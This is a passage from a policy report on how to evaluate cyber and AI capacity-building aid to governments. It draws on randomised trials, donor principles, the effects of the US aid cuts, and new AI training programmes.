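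The closest trial to embedded advisers took place in private firms. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues sent consultants to Indian textile plants and reported the results in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Every plant received a month of diagnosis, and a randomly chosen group then had four more months of intensive help making changes. Those plants adopted about three times as many of the recommended practices as the others, and their productivity rose by 17 percent within a year. A maturity review resembles the month of diagnosis. But officials may have less reason than factory owners to follow the advice, because a ministry does not profit from better management.

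Monitoring equipment can fail to change behaviour for long, even when it comes with penalties for absence. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a scheme in rural Rajasthan that gave nurses machines to stamp the time and date of their shifts and cut the pay of those who were often absent. Attendance rose at first, but the local health administration excused nurses from more and more days, and after about 18 months the scheme had no effect.

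Outside audits had better results. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads under a national programme. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of the projects. When villages learned in advance that auditors would certainly come, the share of spending that independent engineers could not account for fell by eight percentage points. Efforts to get villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average.

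Audits work better if the auditor doesn't depend on the organisation being audited. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. Their auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a common pool and knew that someone might recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their emissions.

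These results transfer best to tasks that many people perform often and that someone can check. Incident reporting fits fairly well. A health ministry could tell half of its hospitals, chosen by lot, that inspectors will compare their AI logs with the incidents they report, and see which half reports more. Compute rules fit badly, because Malaysian customs announced only two seizures of AI servers in 2026, far too few to compare. A country has only one national evaluation institute, so it can't run this kind of comparison on it. A government or a firm agreed to all of these trials, so they can't show what would happen where leaders oppose the norm.

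### Why cyber projects rarely get this kind of test

Sheriff (2025), in *A Tale of Two Conferences*, describes how seldom specialists in cyber capacity building and evaluation meet. At a conference on cyber capacity building in Geneva, the audience was curious about evaluation, but the field as a whole doubts that its effects can be measured and is reluctant to spend tight budgets trying. At the UK Evaluation Society's conference in Glasgow, speakers covered policing, health and housing but never mentioned cybersecurity. Sheriff considers the evidence that cyber projects work weak, and writes from his own mapping of the evidence that randomised trials are "very infrequently attempted". He concedes that such trials may even be unrealistic, but notes that people once made similar arguments about education and policing.

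The effect of assistance to governments is hard to measure partly because there are few governments to compare. Suppose 20 governments get help and 20 don't, and a year later 50 percent of the first group answer a test message within a day, compared with 30 percent of the second. With groups this small, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 30 points, so it could easily be chance. With 200 courts in each group, the margin would be about nine points. Projects that train police officers or judges are therefore much easier to test than projects that advise a cabinet. Sri Lanka trained more than 300 judges over several years. If the organisers had drawn lots for the early places, they could have compared how trained and untrained magistrates handled requests for warrants.

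Researchers can run trials in cybersecurity when they can observe the behaviour from outside. In 2014 a serious flaw called Heartbleed affected a large share of the world's secure websites. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for machines that still had the flaw, warned the operators of a randomly chosen half, and warned the rest later. They reported in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 39.5 percent of the warned group fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8 percent of those still waiting. A national response team could test its own warnings the same way without needing anything from the organisations it warned.

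Oxford and Royal Holloway have been working with a consultancy, Integrity, on what evaluation in the field lacks. GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* sorts the gaps into four areas:

- Theory: practitioners haven't agreed on what kinds of project exist, whom each is for, or how it is supposed to reduce harm.
- Data: it is unclear which figures suit which kind of project, and countries define incidents differently.
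- Methods: there is little guidance on when a trial, a statistical comparison or a close study of one case would give a useful answer.
- Use: few documented examples show an evaluation changing what a donor or government did next.

Participants at a workshop in Accra in November 2023 thought most of the necessary data existed, with exceptions such as the number of incidents per country. According to GCSCC's *Driving impact*, the obstacles were often access, distrust and cost. The organisation that runs a project usually has to pay for collecting data about it, and recipients may not want to share figures that make them look bad. Participants also wanted third parties to evaluate projects. The Gujarat result supports this only if someone other than the project's owner pays the evaluators.

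IGF's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* (2024) uses the example of a new incident response team to show how projects could measure their effects better. Projects already count the people they train and the certificates they award. The slides add the changes that should follow, such as faster detection and closer contact with the organisations the team serves, and suggest ways to observe them. One is to scan those organisations' systems for weaknesses before and after the team issues advice. The slides are more tentative about long-term effects and have a question mark in place of one indicator.

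The project aimed to have practical tools ready for the 2025 conference in Geneva, but said it could not produce all of them without outside funding or help. Sheriff was still arguing at that conference that evaluation deserved investment.

Donors have tried to define in advance the behaviour they want to see. A British programme listed what it expected key people to do, what it would like them to do and what it would love them to do. A donor that does this can't quietly settle for attendance figures. But evidence on the programme's £5.5 million predecessor was thin. The UK government's *Cyber and Tech Security Programme* (2021) reports that every Commonwealth member took steps to improve its cybersecurity, but also that the reviewers could not interview any member state, the Commonwealth Secretariat or the team that ran the earlier programme.

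### What the 2018 study of success factors can show

Hameed, Agrafiotis and colleagues made one of the few attempts to study many projects together in *Analysing Trends and Success Factors of International Cybersecurity Capacity-Building Initiatives*. By July 2018 they had collected 165 initiatives from public sources. They looked for signs of seven success factors taken from earlier writing: coordination, integration of cyber and development expertise, local ownership, sustainability, learning, funding and duration.

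About 84 percent of the initiatives had at least one partner, which the study treated as a sign of coordination. It could not determine whether recipients had real ownership, and it left out funding because only three initiatives indicated a budget. The study therefore shows how often some factors appear, but not whether projects that had them worked better. Its definition of success makes this harder to test, because an initiative must have the approved characteristics as well as meet its aims.

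Its comparison of Mexico and Brazil has a similar weakness. It compares them because Mexico's score on the UN telecoms agency's cybersecurity index rose from 0.32 to 0.66 between 2014 and 2017, while Brazil's fell from 0.71 to 0.59. The agency changed its method between those editions and warned that the scores were not directly comparable.

Hameed and colleagues matched donor-funded initiatives to the Oxford model's five dimensions, counting some initiatives more than once. Of the 209 matches, 98 concerned policy and strategy, which includes incident response, and 69 concerned law. Only seven concerned standards and technology.

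Practitioners put political support first. Pateguana, who coordinates the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise's service for matching members' requests with donors, lists a clear political mandate as the first condition for success. Ghana's record is consistent with this. But donors also choose recipients for their political support. Britain's foreign ministry looked for strong support from the host government when deciding what to fund, so its good results may partly reflect that choice.

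### Ten principles, and the question of conditions

The principles for capacity building that UN members agreed in 2021 also ask for evidence and results. In shortened form, help should:

1. last, and involve many kinds of organisation;
2. have a clear purpose, focus on results and support an open, secure and peaceful internet;
3. rest on evidence, be politically neutral, transparent and accountable, and come without conditions;
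4. respect state sovereignty;
5. include access to technology where it is needed;
6. rest on trust, follow the recipient's own priorities and be voluntary;
7. suit local needs, with both sides sharing the design, delivery and evaluation;
8. keep national policies and plans confidential;
9. respect human rights, include everyone and take account of gender;
10. protect sensitive information.

The second and third principles conflict, because a donor that cannot withhold aid has little power to insist on results. Hakmeh, Swali and Collett (2024), in *A principles-based approach to cyber capacity-building (CCB)*, address this by separating political conditions from programme conditions. Under this distinction, a donor could not demand a vote at the UN in exchange for a forensic laboratory, but it could ask the government to keep paying the laboratory's staff.

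Some cases fall between the two. Suppose a donor had offered Nigeria's police forensic tools in 2020 if parliament first narrowed the offence of sending annoying messages. This demand to change national law looks political, but the ninth principle requires assistance to respect human rights. The donor could have avoided the problem by asking nothing of parliament and paying to train judges instead of providing the tools.

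The principles on confidentiality can also hinder evaluation. They justify withholding a victim's name or a weakness in a ministry's network, but they are a poor reason to hide a yearly count of warrants granted and refused, which exposes nobody.

Cybil Portal's *Tools & Publications*, a page in an online library for the field, says that the principles have had less impact than people hoped, partly because few people understand how to use them. They are also voluntary, and donors lose nothing by ignoring them.

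Since 2012 the World Bank has offered Program-for-Results loans, which release money as checkers confirm that the government has met agreed targets. A payment for passing an AI law would reward the first step of the ladder, while a payment for answering nine out of ten test reports within a day would reward the third. Paying for each incident recorded would be a mistake, since officials could earn more by recording trivial ones.

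### Many donors, and one that left

Hameed and colleagues found 105 organisations leading those 165 initiatives. The number of donors has grown since, and Barmpaliou and Pawlak list several that serve Southeast Asia. A Japanese-funded centre in Bangkok has trained officials since 2018, Singapore opened a centre in 2019, and South Korea began a scheme to develop experts in 2023. These programmes may complement one another, but participants in Accra complained that donors bring variants of the same training and leave other needs neglected.

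Dealing with many donors takes a lot of staff time in a small ministry. Suppose that each year five donors each send two five-day missions and ask for two reports that take three days each to write. An official who handles all of this spends 80 working days a year on it, more than a third of the job. Donors also give more help to "darling" countries, which cooperate readily and share the donors' outlook, than to "orphan" countries that may need it more.

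Having several donors also gives a project some protection if one withdraws. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in American foreign development assistance, which stopped work on projects already under way. In March his administration said it had cancelled 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, and in July the State Department took over the rest. The 83 percent figure can't be applied to cyber projects, because USAID had helped to lead a government-wide cybersecurity partnership but the State Department had its own cyber funds. It is unclear how many cyber projects stopped for good.

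A sudden stop in support damages some kinds of assistance more than others. Software licences and monitoring contracts end on a fixed date and embedded advisers go home, but laws stay in force and courts keep the knowledge of trained magistrates, at least until those magistrates are transferred.

The cuts also created something close to an experiment, because the January freeze applied to most projects whatever their results. Researchers could compare response teams that had relied on American money with similar teams that relied on other donors, looking at how many staff remained and how many hours a day someone answered the phone. The Oxford maturity reviews, which included 44 reassessments by 2024 (GCSCC, *A Decade of Research on Cybersecurity Capacity*, 2024), already record some of the starting points.

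### The AI assistance now on offer

The same eight kinds can be used to sort AI assistance, and most of what governments can get today is training or assessment.

| Programme | Kind of assistance | Delivered or promised | Evidence of changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's readiness reviews | Assessment | Country reports with recommendations | A review alone cannot provide it |
| UN-backed network of AI centres | Peer network without live cases so far; training | Institutions nominated by 14 countries | None yet |
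| Saudi Arabia's Women Elevate course | Short training | 6,000 graduates in a year | Completion figures only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization and related Chinese offers | Training | 5,000 places over five years | Too early |
| World Bank | Advice; loans | A framework for adopting AI | Depends on each loan |
| International network of evaluation institutes | Peer network that runs real tests | Three joint tests | Kenya wrote ten tasks and marked Kiswahili replies |

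The UN-backed network began with a call from Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) records that 14 countries, including India, Rwanda and Vietnam, had nominated institutions by February 2026. Each centre lists the services it can offer the others, which could reduce duplication if ministries use the lists to choose services. The network is also preparing a blueprint for countries that have no centre. To become more like the cybercrime contact points, the centres would have to work on actual problems together, such as the faulty X-ray tool that hospitals in two countries had bought.

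Women Elevate, run by a UNESCO centre in Saudi Arabia, is a 26-hour online course in AI skills that leads to a Microsoft certificate. Its organisers report 29,000 registrations, 6,000 graduates from 86 countries and an 89 percent completion rate. Only 21 percent of those who registered graduated, so the completion rate must refer to a smaller group, perhaps those who had been given a place. Kenya has used the course to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. With so many applicants, the organisers could offer places to public servants by lottery and ask a year later whether the winners' offices do anything differently, such as testing an AI tool before buying it.

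UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a global fund for AI capacity, with a target of $3 billion. Such a fund could pay for any of the eight kinds of assistance, so its rules on what counts as a result would matter as much as its size.

China's offer, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, is newer. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The organisation had not settled its leadership by early August. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as independent and following the purposes of the UN Charter, while China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it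 outside the UN system.

At the conference where the organisation was announced, President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, an average of 1,000 a year. India's long-running programme for foreign officials offers about 10,000 fully funded places a year, though only some of its courses cover AI. Neither figure indicates how many trainees will deal with safety or return to a job where they can use what they learned.

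The new organisations already share members. Brazil, China, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan belong to both the UN-backed network and the Shanghai organisation's founding group, and Vietnam, another network member, signed the Shanghai agreement on 31 July, as Fudan University (2026) reports. A government can reasonably accept help from both, but its few AI officials will have to attend both sets of meetings, just as cyber officials already attend meetings with multiple donors.

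The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends that developing countries start by adopting existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages, data and needs. It warns that institutions and skills are often too weak for AI to deliver much quickly. A tool adapted to a new language also needs a safety test in that language, and a loan that pays for the adaptation could pay for the test as well. The Gujarat trial suggests that the lender or the regulator should choose the evaluator and pay from a common pool, and that the company selling the tool should have no say in either.
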